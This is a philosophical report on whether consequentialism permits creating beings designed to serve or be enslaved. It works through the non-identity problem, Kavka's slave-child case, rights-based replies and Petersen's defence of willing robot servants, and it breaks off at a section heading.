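# Whether consequentialism can permit creating beings who are designed to be enslaved

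## The question, the cases and the terms

Whether it can be right to create beings who will spend their lives serving others is a question in population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting who will exist. Nearly everyone agrees that enslaving a person is wrong, however much good might come of it. The matter is less clear when the being would never have lived if nobody had wanted its labour and its life contains more good than bad, and less clear still when its makers have given it a wish to serve. Philosophers have discussed such cases with human children as the example and, more recently, with artificial minds, whose makers could choose the minds' desires as well as whether to create them. Consequentialism holds that whether an act is right depends only on how good its outcome is compared with the alternatives. The question is hardest for this view because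 adding a contented life whose labour makes other people better off does not seem to make the outcome bad.

The agreed principle does not settle the question, because enslaving ordinarily means taking freedom from someone who had it. Unlike a captive, a being created to serve has no earlier life to compare with its servitude. The Slavery Convention of 1926, whose history the international lawyer Jean Allain traces in *Slavery Convention*, defines the slave trade to include acquiring a person "with intent to reduce him to slavery", which implies that he was not already a slave. But it defines slavery itself as a "status or condition", which a person can have from birth.

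Many people have been born into slavery. Hanson, in *The Future of Slavery*, notes that slave populations usually dwindled until war replenished them, and that the American South was unusual in raising slaves from birth. Those children had no earlier freedom to lose, as their captured forebears had, yet nobody thinks they were wronged less. So the loss of an earlier freedom cannot be all that makes slavery wrong. A child born on a plantation could complain of being held, because the owner could have freed that same child on any day of its life, but this leaves open whether the child could also complain of having been brought into the world.

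### Creating, designing and holding

The debate often conflates three acts: creating a being that would not otherwise exist, designing its desires, and keeping it in service once it exists. *Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) begins with a case in which they are easy to conflate, the Deltas of Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*. Their society breeds them as a servile caste, gives them electric shocks as babies so that they will hate flowers, and then has them work for the castes above. Bales remarks that this is not a clean thought experiment. Breeding the Deltas both creates and shapes them, the shocks alter children who already exist, and they then spend their lives in service.

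Altering someone is different from designing someone. Petersen (2007), in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building robots that want to serve, but only if they have those desires from the beginning. Petersen thinks it is plainly wrong to give an existing person, human or machine, servile desires that the person would have rejected. This distinction is easy to draw for a robot whose character is complete when it starts up, but harder for a system that acquires its character gradually. Bales observes that machine learning might change a system's desires during training, which could amount to brainwashing, but sets the complication aside.

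Holding is the act closest to historical slavery, and it comes in degrees. Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as separate rights, and describes how owners have used them in different ways. The owner of a galley rower kept all three and used pain as a threat. Domestic slaves often decided how to do their work and kept a little income, which some eventually used to buy their freedom. In the cities of the American South, many slaves owed their owners a payment or a share of their earnings but otherwise mostly chose their own jobs and lodgings. Even they were not free to leave. Unlike creating and designing, which happen once, holding continues over time, and the holder can stop doing it.

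Each act can occur without the others. An ordinary slave-owner holds people he did not create. Makers can create and design a servant without holding it. The servants in Bales's argument, for example, could leave at any time and stay only because of what they want. Bales objects to creating them, and treats how to behave towards them once they exist as a separate question. Petersen approves of creating a robot that longs to do laundry, but thinks it would be slavery to force the robot to continue after it had reasoned its way out of that longing. Someone can therefore consistently condemn making a servant but think it kindest to let it serve once it exists, or approve of making a servant but condemn holding it.

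### Two meanings of "slavery"

Whether a willing servant is a slave depends on what "slave" means. In one sense, slavery is forcing a person to work against their will. Petersen takes such forcing to be a necessary condition of slavery. Petersen grants that enslaving a creature of any degree of intelligence is probably wrong, but argues that a robot that has wanted to serve from the start is not a slave, because it does not work against its will. The Forced Labour Convention of 1930, printed in the United Nations treaty series (United Nations 1949), uses a similar definition. It covers work that someone exacts "under the menace of any penalty" and for which the worker has not volunteered. A being that volunteers and works without any threat of penalty falls outside this definition.

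That, however, is the legal definition of forced labour, and the law defines slavery differently. The 1926 convention defines a slave as a person over whom somebody exercises any or all of "the powers attaching to the right of ownership". This definition does not depend on the slave's will. Allain points out that substantially the same definition appears in a supplementary convention of 1956 and in the 1998 statute of the International Criminal Court.

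*Kunarac et al* (2002) is an appeal judgment in the case-law records of the IRMCT, the successor to the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The judges held that a prosecutor need not prove that the victim did not consent, because enslavement arises from the claim to rights of ownership. Consent could matter only as evidence of whether the accused had exercised powers of ownership. The signs of enslavement they listed include control of movement, measures to prevent escape, and psychological control.

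The judges also quoted a 1947 ruling from the trial of Oswald Pohl that there is no such thing as benevolent slavery. That ruling concerns slaves whose masters feed and house them well, but it still describes their labour as compulsory and their servitude as involuntary, so only the point about consent bears on a being that wants to serve.

Republican political philosophers reach a similar meaning from their view that freedom is the absence of a master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* gives one of their standard examples, a group of slaves whose well-meaning master mostly leaves them alone. A shrewd slave may learn to stay in the master's favor. But the master could still interfere whenever he wanted, and on the republican view that is enough to make them unfree. In this second sense, slavery is subjection to another's control, whatever the slave wants.

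Petersen's test and the test of control give different results for a servant that wants only to serve, but whose makers designed it that way, own it and would stop it from leaving. It is not a slave by Petersen's test, because it does nothing against its will, but it is one by the test of control, because its makers run its life and would keep doing so if its wishes changed. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing "Safe" and "Aligned" AI Persons (Even If They're Happy)*, uses "slave" in the wider sense to describe Klara, the devoted artificial companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. He judges that her manufacturers made a slave who could not even desire freedom. Bales's servants, who may leave whenever they like, are harder to classify. Nobody owns or restrains them, so they are slaves by the test of control only if giving a being the desire to serve is itself a way of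 controlling it.

Deciding whether a willing servant is a slave does not settle whether creating one is wrong. If it is a slave, a critic still has to show that what makes slavery wrong is present in its case, and if it is not, designing it may be wrong for some other reason. The wider meaning of "slave" is more convenient because it does not assume that wanting to serve affects whether a being is a slave. In this report, a slave is a being in the service of others who control its labour and do not let it leave, whatever it wants. A willing servant is a being whose makers designed it to want to serve, and whether it is also a slave is in dispute. Neither term follows the usage of Bryson (2010), who wrote that robots should be slaves but meant servants that people own and that are not persons.

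### What the moral theories count

Suppose a consequentialist has promised to meet a friend and passes an injured stranger on the way. He decides whether to stop by comparing the outcomes of stopping and not stopping, and his promise matters only through the consequences of keeping or breaking it. Deontologists hold instead that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best outcome, for instance because they violate a right. In *Parfit's Ethics*, Chappell (2021) reports a prominent objection that consequentialism too easily permits killing innocent people whenever doing so would save a larger number. Many deontologists treat the prohibition on killing as a constraint, meaning that it holds even when breaking it once would prevent several breaches by others. A constraint against enslaving would forbid enslaving one person even if doing so would lead two other slavers to give up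 their plans to enslave one person each.

Consequentialists disagree about what makes an outcome good. Utilitarians think that only welfare counts, meaning how well lives go for those who live them. If a flood destroys a cave painting that nobody would ever have seen, a utilitarian sees nothing bad in the loss, but another consequentialist might count it as bad in itself.

Utilitarians disagree about how to count the welfare of beings created by a choice. Narveson (1967) distinguished the question of whether to produce a person because that person would be happy from the question of whether to do so because other people would be happier as a result. On the total view, both considerations count equally, since an outcome is better the greater its total welfare, including the welfare of the beings created. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only by being better or worse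 for particular people, so creating a good life is permissible but never required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* quotes Narveson's later formula that morality favours "making people happy" and is neutral about "making happy people".

The same entry describes a case of Jeff McMahan's in which a couple with two children consider having a third, who would be very happy but a burden to the others. Suppose, with invented figures, that the two children would each have a welfare of 50 without a new sibling and 40 with one, and that the third child would also have 40. Having the third child would raise total welfare from 100 to 120, so the larger family is better on the total view. On the person-affecting view, each of the two existing children loses 10 if the third is born, and nobody loses anything if the third is never born. The narrow version of this view,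 one of several, counts only the welfare of those who exist whichever option the couple choose, so it excludes the third child's 40.

A life worth living is one that contains more good than bad for the one who lives it. Someone with a painful chronic illness who also has friends and absorbing work may well have such a life, while a baby who lives for a few weeks in unrelieved pain does not. A life can meet this low standard and still be far worse than the person had any reason to put up with, as a slave's life may be.

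### The non-identity problem

If the servant's life is worth living, it is hard to say how the people who made it have wronged it. Philosophers first noticed this problem in human reproduction. Each person comes from one particular egg and sperm, so almost any change in the parents' plans, even a delay of less than a second, would very probably have produced somebody else. Derek Parfit, who did much to found population ethics, imagined a fourteen-year-old girl who has a child instead of waiting several years. A later child would have had a better start in life, but it would have been a different child. The child she has would otherwise never have existed, and its life is worth living, so her choice was not worse for it, and need not have been worse for anyone else. Most people still think she should have waited.

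Parfit also stated the thought behind this problem, that "what is bad must be bad for someone". If that is true, the girl has done nothing bad. The non-identity problem is the difficulty of saying how an act wrongs someone who has a life worth living and would not have existed without that act. It arises in a harsher form for Gregory Kavka's couple, who conceive a child under a contract to hand it over as a slave.

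The problem applies to creating a being. It also applies to designing one if, as Petersen assumes, a being with quite different basic desires would have been a different being. It does not apply to holding a being as a slave, because a slave whom the owner releases remains the same individual and can be better off as a result.

A being's existence may also depend less strictly on its servitude than it does for Kavka's child, who would very probably not have been conceived without the contract. Suppose some makers could create a being and leave it free, but would never pay to do so if they could not have its labour. Then only the makers' unwillingness, and nothing about the being's origins, ties it to service. Much of the disagreement is over whether people who could have given the very same being a better life may defend what they did by saying that they would otherwise have made nothing.

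### A worked example

This report uses a small numerical example to compare the theories. Some makers have three options: create no one (None), create a being and hold it in service (Hold), or create the same being and leave it free (Free). In the unwilling case, the being would rather not serve. In the willing case, its makers have designed it to want to serve. For simplicity, the existing people, including the makers, count as one person.

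| Case | Option | New being | Existing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unwilling | None | 0 | 0 |
| Unwilling | Hold | +20 | +30 |
| Unwilling | Free | +70 | −10 |
| Willing | None | 0 | 0 |
| Willing | Hold | +60 | +30 |
| Willing | Free | +20 | −10 |

The figures represent lifetime welfare on a single scale, with all side effects included. For the existing people, 0 is their welfare if they create no one. They gain 30 from the being's labour, and they lose 10 if they pay to create it and get nothing back. Adding 100 to each of their entries would not change any of the comparisons.

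The new being's 0 marks the point above which a life is worth living, so it is not arbitrary in this way. Under None, there is no being to have a level of welfare, and the philosopher David Heyd denies that anyone can compare a person's welfare with that person's never existing. But the 0 in that row need only mean that the being adds nothing to the sum.

All four lives in the table are worth living. The unwilling being does much better free (70) than held (20). The willing servant does better held (60) than free (20), because freeing it takes away the occupation it cares about most. Someone who thinks that liberty or a wide range of pursuits makes a life better, whether or not the person wants them, would dispute the 60. The example uses 60 anyway to give the defender of willing servitude the most favourable case.

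The options also change with time. The makers can choose None, Hold or Free before they create the being, but only Hold or Free once it exists.

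## Creating an unwilling slave whose life is worth living

Most discussion of creating unwilling slaves starts from a case Gregory Kavka invented in 1982. A couple sign a binding contract with a wealthy man to conceive a child and hand it over to him at birth as a slave, in return for $50,000. In the version on the philosopher Jean Kazez's blog (Kazez 2010, *The Ethics of Procreation*), the couple want the money for a yacht, and they know when they sign that they cannot back out. The buyer is an evil man but turns out to be a fairly enlightened master. The child suffers and would be much better off free, but its life is worth living and it does not wish that it had never been born.

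*The Paradox of Future Individuals* (Kavka 1982) examines an argument that Parfit, Robert Adams and Thomas Schwartz had each discovered. Present policies affect who conceives and when, so they largely determine who will live in the distant future. If those people have lives worth living, they seem to have no complaint against the policies, because without them they would never have existed. The argument reaches the surprising conclusion that nobody now has an obligation to promote the welfare of people beyond the next few generations. The slave child raises the same problem within a single family. Kavka called the couple's conduct "outrageous", and the puzzle is to explain why it is.

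### Why harm does not explain the wrong

The obvious explanation is that the couple harm the child. But there is an argument that they do not, and that conceiving the child is therefore not wrong at all:

1. If the couple had refused the contract, this child would never have existed.
2. The child's life is worth living, so it is no worse for the child than never existing.
3. So the couple do not make the child worse off by conceiving it under the contract.
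4. They do not make anybody else worse off either.
5. An act is wrong only if it makes somebody worse off.
6. So it is not wrong to conceive the child under the contract.

The first premise depends on the timing of conception, since without the contract the couple would almost certainly have had a different child or none. Parfit (1984), in *The Non-Identity Problem*, showed that the second premise does not depend on whether causing someone to exist can benefit that person. If it can, a child with a life worth living has received a benefit, and if it cannot, the child has still lost nothing, because a life worth living is not worse than no life. The fourth premise is stipulated in the story, where the couple get their money and the buyer gets what he paid for.

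Someone might reply that "the couple's child" would have been better off if they had refused. Parfit considered the same reply in the case of the fourteen-year-old mother, and compared it to praising a general for always being on the winning side. A general can manage that without military skill by changing sides whenever he is about to lose. Similarly, if the couple refused the contract, their child would be free, but only because they would have a different child, so the child who would have been enslaved would gain nothing.

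Melinda Roberts rejects the claim that the child is no worse off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that no law of physics prevented the couple from refusing the contract and still conceiving at the same moment and in the same way. This was very unlikely to produce the same child, but before the couple acted, it was just as unlikely that they would conceive this particular child under the contract. Suppose the chance was one in a million either way, and the child's welfare would be 20 as a slave and 70 if free. The child's expected welfare is then 20 millionths with the contract and 70 millionths without it, so signing was worse for the child.

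A critic can object that without the contract this couple would not have had any child. Roberts replies that this is only a prediction of what they would have done, whereas the question is what they could have done for the child. How widely her argument applies therefore depends on whether unwillingness to have a child on better terms can exclude those terms from the comparison. The makers in the worked example need no coincidence, because Free is one of their options.

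Other philosophers think an act can harm someone without making them worse off overall. For Elizabeth Harman, causing someone pain, disease or disability is enough to harm them. In Seana Shiffrin's example, a gold bar falls from the sky as a gift and hits someone on the head, which harms them even though they end up richer. The slave child suffers harm in this sense. But so does every child, since every life contains some pain, and so does a patient who has open-heart surgery. To say when such harm is wrong, one must weigh it against the good that comes with it, and in the slave child's life the good is greater.

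Kazez suggests that a slight surplus of good is not enough to justify causing so much bad. In the discussion under her post, she imagines skipping her medicine and becoming wildly fun and wildly nasty to her children, so that their lives contain barely more good than bad. Skipping it would be wrong, but it would also make those children worse off than if she had taken it, so the example does not show that causing a mixed life is wrong when the child could not have had a better one.

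### Creating someone as a means only

Kavka's own answer adapts Immanuel Kant's principle that one must treat rational beings as ends in themselves and never as a means only. Someone who hires a plumber uses the plumber as a means, but not as a means only, provided that the plumber may refuse the job and receives fair pay. Kant's principle concerns how to treat people, but the couple's child does not yet exist when they sign their contract. Kavka therefore widened the principle to cover creating people, proposing that people refrain from "treating rational beings or their creation as a means only" (quoted in Hurley and Weinberg, 2015, *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*). Many parents want a child partly for their own benefit, such as for company or help on a farm, and can still value the child for itself, whereas the couple conceive theirs only to get the money.

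Parfit published a reply in the same volume of the journal. Later, in *On What Matters* (2011), he interpreted Kant in a way that would make Kavka's rule much weaker. As Hurley and Weinberg explain it, Parfit thought Kant's principle was essentially that nobody may treat a person in a way to which that person could not rationally consent. A person can have reason to consent to something because it would be better for them or because it would be better impartially. Where people cannot consent at the time, Parfit suggested treating them only in ways that they would later be glad of. A slave child who is glad to be alive would pass this test, so the couple would not have treated it merely as a means, however little they cared about it. But the child could be glad that it was conceived and still object to being sold.

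Kazez raises a different difficulty through a case in which the parents do not use the child. Everyone born in one state becomes a slave at eighteen, while everyone born in a second state is free. A couple visiting the slave state want a child and have no contraception with them. They conceive one, reckoning that the child's life will still be worth living. If they waited until they left, they would have a different child, who would be free. They have no bad intentions and gain nothing from the child's slavery, but Kazez still thinks they do wrong.

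Hurley and Weinberg could agree, because they use "mere means" more broadly. For them, anyone who discounts another person's claims treats that person as a mere means, even if doing so serves no purpose. On this reading, we cannot use Kavka's rule to settle the case until we specify what claims the child has.

### The airline and the surgeon

James Woodward proposed in 1986 that people in the child's position have rights, and that rights do more than protect their holders' overall welfare. In his best-known example, an airline refuses to sell Smith a ticket because Smith is black, and the plane then crashes, killing everyone aboard. The refusal saved Smith's life, but it still violated Smith's right not to suffer discrimination. If everyone likewise has a right not to be born a slave, the couple violate that right even though the child is no worse off.

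Parfit had already considered and rejected an appeal to rights in 1984. Magnusson (2019), in *Children's rights and the non-identity problem*, recounts a letter to *The Times* that Parfit cited. After a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies, a man whose mother was fourteen when he was born wrote to protest. His early life had been hard, but he enjoyed living and denied that it would have been better if he had never existed. Parfit argued that if this man had a right to a good start in life, he would waive it. A slave child who is glad to be alive would presumably waive it too.

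In his reply to Woodward, Parfit added the case of a surgeon who amputates an unconscious patient's arm to save her life. The surgeon has not asked her, but does not violate her rights. Parfit thought this was because she would have consented. He thought one could say the same of a child whose life is worth living, since such a life is no worse for the child than not existing. Woodward answered that the surgeon differs from the airline because the surgeon never violates the patient's rights. He also argued that the Nazis violated Viktor Frankl's rights even if Frankl believed that he gained insight from his time in a concentration camp. Parfit responded to that example by arguing that a person's rights depend at least partly on their interests.

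Woodward's answer is correct, but it does not explain why the surgeon's act is innocent and the airline's is not. The airline case is also an imperfect analogy, because the airline saved Smith by accident, whereas the couple know that the child will exist only because of their contract.

Magnusson offers two better reasons for distinguishing the couple from the surgeon. First, the patient dies if the surgeon does nothing, but nobody suffers a loss if the couple do nothing, because there is no child to go without a life. Second, the surgeon responds to an emergency that somebody else caused, while parents who conceive a child in bad conditions put it in its predicament themselves. They are more like a surgeon who deliberately crashes into the patient's car in order to operate on her. Amputation might be the best thing for her once she was trapped, but that would hardly excuse him.

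### Wronging without harming

Hurley and Weinberg explain the dispute between Woodward and Parfit by distinguishing three kinds of reason. A *first-personal* reason, as they use the term, concerns what is better or worse for a particular person, and a *third-personal* reason concerns what is better or worse overall. Both are reasons to bring about one state of the world rather than another. A *second-personal* reason, an idea they take from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, arises from a claim one person has on another. Suppose a man is standing on a woman's foot. Her pain is bad, which gives any bystander some reason to help end it. She can also demand that he get off, which gives him a reason that applies to him as the person hurting her. Such claims can act as constraints.

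On this account, a person wrongs someone by violating her second-personal claims, which he can do without making her worse off. Hurley and Weinberg borrow an example from the legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein. A plastic surgeon anaesthetises a sleeping woman and improves her appearance without her consent. Unlike in the airline case, the surgeon meant to benefit her, and she may agree that he has, but he has still wronged her.

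Parfit could reply that the surgeon should have asked her first, which is impossible with a child who has not yet been conceived. Another of their examples is therefore more useful. Someone redecorates a mountaineer's living room to her taste while she is out of reach in the Himalayas. She would have agreed if he had been able to ask, but he still had no right to do it. So the fact that a person would have consented does not always make up for the lack of consent, even when nobody could have asked her.

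The three kinds of reason also show why the slave child is a harder case than the fourteen-year-old's. Parfit gave a third-personal explanation of what is wrong with the girl's choice. He proposed that if the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived instead. This principle counts against the girl's choice but does not apply to Kavka's couple if they would otherwise have had no child, since the number of people then differs. In a footnote, Hurley and Weinberg list the slave child among the cases that third-personal reasons cannot address at all. They suppose that her life is worth living and that her labour brings others a modest benefit, too small to justify enslaving a child who already existed. On these assumptions, there is more welfare in the world with her than without her.

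The footnote claims slightly too much. A consequentialist who counted slavery as bad in itself might rank the outcome with the slave child below the one without her. But that ranking would explain only why the outcome is bad, and Hurley and Weinberg also want to explain how the couple have wronged the child herself.

Hurley and Weinberg support their account by comparing it with the law of negligence. A company that carelessly pollutes drinking water is liable to the people it injures, including those born after the pollution. It remains liable even if an injured person benefited on balance. They conclude that non-identity is not a problem for the law and need not be one for a morality with the same structure.

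The comparison is weakest in the lawsuits most like Kavka's case. In an action for "wrongful life", a child with a serious genetic disorder sues the medical staff whose negligence led to its birth, for instance by failing to warn its parents of the risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most courts have rejected such claims, since the child would not have existed if the staff had done their job. So judges do worry about non-identity when the careless act brought the claimant into existence. The slave child may have a stronger case, because other people inflict slavery, whereas the doctors did not cause the disorder. But this difference supports a complaint primarily against the buyer, and only secondarily against the parents.

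Hurley and Weinberg's main argument concerns gladness. They distinguish two readings of Parfit's claim that the child would endorse what its parents did. On one reading, the child would choose a life in slavery over no life, if it could choose. But giving a robber your money to save your life does not make him its rightful owner, and consent under a threat of non-existence is no better. Kavka himself had noted that an agreement someone would accept under coercion need not be fair.

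Alternatively, Parfit might mean only that the child is glad to have been born. Hurley and Weinberg answer him with his own view of the fourteen-year-old's child. Parfit thought that this child could be glad of his life and still judge that his mother should have waited, because his gladness rests on what is good for him, not on what is better overall. Hurley and Weinberg add that his gladness doesn't rule out a judgement about what his mother owed him either, since a person can be glad that something happened and still have a claim against whoever did it.

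This seems right, and Magnusson adds a reason to think that later approval justifies very little. Suppose the unconscious patient wakes and objects to the operation on religious grounds that the surgeon could not have known about. The surgeon still acted rightly, so later approval cannot be what makes the operation permissible. Expecting approval is not enough either, because a cult that finds someone unconscious and brainwashes him can confidently expect his thanks. The cult example is even more troubling for makers who design a servant to be grateful.

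None of this establishes that the couple violate a claim. Ripstein remarks that people worry about missing consent only when an act would be wrong without it. Ordinary parents also create children without their consent, and Hurley and Weinberg do not think this wrongs the children. They leave open what standard of care parents must meet, though they say it should depend partly on parents' motives and on how easily they could do better. Any existing child clearly has a claim not to be enslaved, but it is uncertain whether the couple can violate that claim before the child exists.

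### Owing something to a person who does not yet exist

David Heyd argues that parents cannot wrong a child by conceiving it, because duties correspond to the rights of identifiable people. The airline owed its duty to Smith, but the couple are deciding whether there will be anyone to whom they could owe a duty, and they cannot identify in advance the child they would have.

Magnusson replies that people have rights because of the kind of being they are, not which individual they are. Jones or Brown would have had the same right against discrimination in Smith's place in the queue. The holder of a right also need not exist when someone does the thing that will violate it. Magnusson takes an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, in which a man hides a bomb in a kindergarten with a timer set for six years. The five-year-olds it kills did not exist when he planted it, but he clearly violated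 a duty to them.

Those children, however, would have existed whether or not he had planted the bomb, whereas the slave child exists only because of the contract. A defender of the couple will say that this difference matters. The best answer is that the couple's duty is conditional. They do not owe any possible child its existence, and nobody has a complaint if they refrain from creating one. But if they do create a child, it will be an actual person with rights, and they must not create it for a life in which they know others will violate those rights. Woodward compares creating a child whose rights cannot be fulfilled to knowingly making a promise one cannot keep. Nobody has to offer to paint a friend's house, but someone who promises to, knowing that a heart condition rules out physical work, wrongs the friend by promising.

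Parfit objected that it is strange to say someone violated a right that nobody could have fulfilled. The objection has some force when a child has an incurable disorder that it could not have existed without. It has much less force against the slave child's right to be free, because the buyer could fulfil that right by releasing the child.

Hurley and Weinberg describe a case in which one careless act affects both an existing person and a future one. Smith has a serious disease that will soon cease to be infectious. Unwilling to wait, he sleeps with Jones without telling her, and infects both her and the child they conceive. Jones clearly has a complaint, and according to Hurley and Weinberg the child has the same one, since Smith put his own gratification before the claims of each. The complaints differ somewhat, because if Smith had waited, Jones would have been healthy but a different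 child would have been conceived. Someone who thinks that wronging a person requires making them worse off will accept only Jones's complaint, so the case illustrates Hurley and Weinberg's view better than it supports it.

### Conceiving, selling and holding

Much of what is outrageous in Kavka's story happens after the child is conceived. Kazez grants that the couple did many wrong things, including selling a child, and asks only whether creating the child was wrong.

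The buyer who holds the child cannot appeal to the non-identity problem, since he could release the same child. His $50,000 offer helped bring the child into existence, but that does not entitle him to the child's labour, just as paying for a fertility treatment would not.

Handing the child over at birth is also an ordinary harm if the couple have a choice, because the child already exists and they could keep it. The contract they signed can hardly give the buyer a claim against the child, since it is a contract to deliver somebody into slavery. In Kazez's version, the couple cannot back out. If that means someone would take the baby by force, their last free choice was to sign and conceive, and their responsibility for the handover comes from that choice.

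The remaining question is whether it is wrong to conceive the child. The couple's best defence is to treat conceiving and selling the child as a single plan. They would never have had a child without the sale, so the child's only alternatives were slavery and never existing. Few would accept this defence if the people concerned already existed. Magnusson mentions factories that pay poor workers unfairly for dangerous work in places with no better jobs. The workers are better off than if the factories had never opened, and the factories might not have opened if they had had to pay fairly. The factories still wrong the workers, because employers owe their workers fair pay. Similarly, if holding the child as a slave is wrong, then conceiving the child is the first step in a plan to wrong someone.

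On this account, conceiving the child is wrong because of what the couple intend to happen afterwards. Suppose that the buyer dies before the birth, and the couple bring the child up free and treat it well. By Kavka's rule they have still done wrong, because they created the child only as a means. By the standard of negligence law, it is less clear that the child has a complaint, because the injury they risked never happened. It seems more natural to say that the couple were wicked when they conceived the child, but that the child escaped the main thing they would have owed it an apology for. This also suggests that slavery is the gravest wrong in Kavka's story, even if it is not the only one.

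### Enslaved parents

Kazez sets three conditions on any principle that explains what Kavka's couple did wrong in creating the child. It should not imply that parents must always have the best child they can, or that anybody has an obligation to have children. The third condition, which matters most for slavery, is that the principle should not imply that American slaves acted wrongly when they had children before abolition, knowing the children would be slaves.

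A simple right not to be born a slave fails this test, because if the couple violate it by conceiving a child who will be enslaved, so do parents who are slaves themselves. On Kazez's blog, one reader suggested that the benefit of having a child, or the parents' right to have one, might outweigh the wrong. Kazez asked how that could be if the wrong was really serious. She then doubted her own condition, wondering whether having children in slavery had been defensible or merely understandable.

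Magnusson's theory has the same problem. He thinks that children have a right to be born into conditions that will meet their basic needs, including health, shelter, protection from abuse and adequate parental care. The philosopher David DeGrazia would excuse parents who cannot provide such conditions through no fault of their own, but Magnusson would not. He grants that these parents are less to blame and that others may owe them help, but maintains that their children may still have been wronged. It is hard to avoid applying this conclusion to many enslaved parents, whose owners could sell or beat the children at will.

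The condition is easier to meet if the wrong depends on whether the parents took part in enslaving the child. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hallie Liberto argues that Kavka's couple wrongfully exploit their child by treating it unfairly compared with people who already exist. When enslaved parents have a child, the slaveholders, rather than the parents, exploit it and are morally liable. Enslaved parents who love their child also do not violate Kavka's rule, because they have not created it only as a means. Hurley and Weinberg can add that enslaved parents had no easy way to do better, whereas the couple only had to do without a yacht.

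But exploitation does not explain what Kazez's travellers do wrong, since they gain nothing from the child's slavery. Their wrong is closer to recklessness, because they could have avoided the danger by waiting until they had left and did not bother. An enslaved couple who waited would still have been slaves, so a duty to avoid easily avoidable danger would apply to the travellers but not to them. No single feature of the parents' conduct seems to explain every case. A principle that meets Kazez's condition has to take account of who does the enslaving, who profits from it, and what else the parents could have done.

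### Accepting that the conception was not wrong

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Boonin instead accepts the argument from harm and its conclusion that it is not wrong to conceive a child whose life is worth living and who could not have had a better one. He thinks this conclusion seems counterintuitive because the cases are so unusual. Ordinarily, when people choose something that leaves a child badly off, they make that child worse off than it would otherwise have been. This is not true in a non-identity case, but that is hard to keep in mind, so in his view people see a wrong where there is none.

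Boonin also objects to the appeal to rights. He suspects that philosophers credit children with a right to more than a life worth living only because they need that right to reach the verdict they want. Magnusson answers that future children have this right because existing children have corresponding rights. This answer is especially strong for slavery, because nobody invented the right not to be a slave in order to solve a puzzle about conception. Boonin can still question whether that right gives the child a complaint about being conceived as well as about being enslaved.

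The Encyclopedia entry makes a simple objection to Boonin's explanation of the intuition. Philosophers who have studied these cases for decades have the distinction clearly in mind, and many still think the choices are wrong. But Boonin could explain the slave child's case better than he does. Some of the outrage people feel about the conception may really be about the sale and the lifetime of bondage, which do make an existing child worse off. Kazez's travellers test this explanation, because they neither sell nor hold anyone. The judgement that they do wrong is surely less firm than the judgement about the couple.

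Even if Boonin is right, his conclusion does not excuse selling the child or holding it as a slave, and, as the Encyclopedia entry interprets him, it covers only cases in which the child would, at least very probably, not have existed without its bad circumstances. Heyd's position is broader. Some of what he writes suggests that people who control whether someone exists cannot make that person worse off by creating them, even if they could have given the same person a better life. The makers in the worked example could have given the same being a better life, so Boonin's reasoning does not protect them from the charge of having harmed it by creating it to be a slave, though Heyd's might.

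## The argument that creating willing servants wrongs no one

Kavka's slave child would have been much better off free, but a servant that loves its work might be worse off if freed. Petersen, a utilitarian, argued in 2007 that making such servants is permissible. He had not expected to reach this conclusion, and the few people who had written on the subject disagreed.

### The thesis and its limits

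Petersen defends building and employing non-human persons who "desire, by design, to do tasks humans find unpleasant or inconvenient". He uses "person" to mean a being with the same moral standing as a human, whatever it consists of, so he cannot defend the practice by saying the servants are only machines. In *Designing People to Serve* (2011), he divides the claim into three parts: an artefact can be a person in every relevant sense, it can be the dedicated servant its makers intended, and they need not have wronged it by making it that way.

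He thinks no argument is needed for a robot that chose service from among many possible aims, since it would be a volunteer. He rejects slavery, which he defines by the use of force, and he rejects imposing servile desires on people who already exist. He is also strongly inclined to say that nobody can own a person. In 2011 he added that nobody should design a person who longs to kill, who will predictably be miserable, or who craves dangerous work.

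It may be hard to make a servant that wants to serve from the start. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain. Her makers cannot directly write in the values they want, so they have to cultivate them through long training, and for much of that time she probably already has emotions and conscious thoughts. Petersen's argument about servants that want to serve from the start does not cover her, because her makers are changing someone who already exists. Her eventual consent cannot justify the training either, because the training produces that consent. This objection does not apply to a servant that did want to serve from the start, so that case needs a separate answer.

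### Dogs, laundry and the Person-o-Matic

Petersen starts with retrievers, which breeders have given an obvious joy in fetching. It is not unkind to let a retriever fetch, even when this is useful to its owner. He then supposes that someone could make the dog as intelligent as a person without changing what it enjoys. A typical human would find a life of fetching unfulfilling, but only because humans lack the retriever's desires. Petersen thinks of intelligence as adaptability in pursuit of goals, whatever they are, so a mind could combine human intelligence with a passion for clean laundry, which would be no more arbitrary than the human liking for tea.

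The 2011 paper extends this reasoning with the Person-o-Matic, an imaginary machine that makes biological or robotic people to order. One button makes a baby from a couple's DNA, which seems no worse than in vitro fertilisation, and another makes a robot with similar interests. Further buttons make people who love mathematics or sculpture more than usual, then people who enjoy making others happy more than anything else, and finally people who long to look after particular children or to keep the sewers clean. Anyone who would press the first button but not the last has to explain what makes the two cases different.

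Petersen argues that people with designed desires are not less free. He imagines that natural selection, millions of years from now, gives humans the same desires. Those humans would be as free as people are today, and the machine could make an exact copy of one of them. Petersen finds it hard to believe that the copy would be less free only because of its origin.

This reply shows at most that the servant is as free as anyone else. It does not settle whether the makers acted well, because natural selection, unlike the makers, has no intentions or obligations. Someone who slips into a river may suffer the same harm as someone pushed in by an enemy, but only the person who was pushed has been wronged. Critics such as Bales also deny that a person's autonomy depends only on what the person is like now.

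The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reduces Petersen's argument to a few steps. It is not wrong, other things being equal, for people to have their deepest desires satisfied. Makers could create a person whose deepest desire was to serve them, and could give that person the opportunity to do so. So it would not be wrong to create such a person. Danaher calls these servants slaves, a description Petersen rejects. The conclusion does not follow, because the first step concerns satisfying a desire that someone already has, while the conclusion concerns creating someone who will have it. It can be right to satisfy a desire that it was wrong to instil, so Petersen also has to show that creating such a person is not wrong.

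### The comparison with engineered humans

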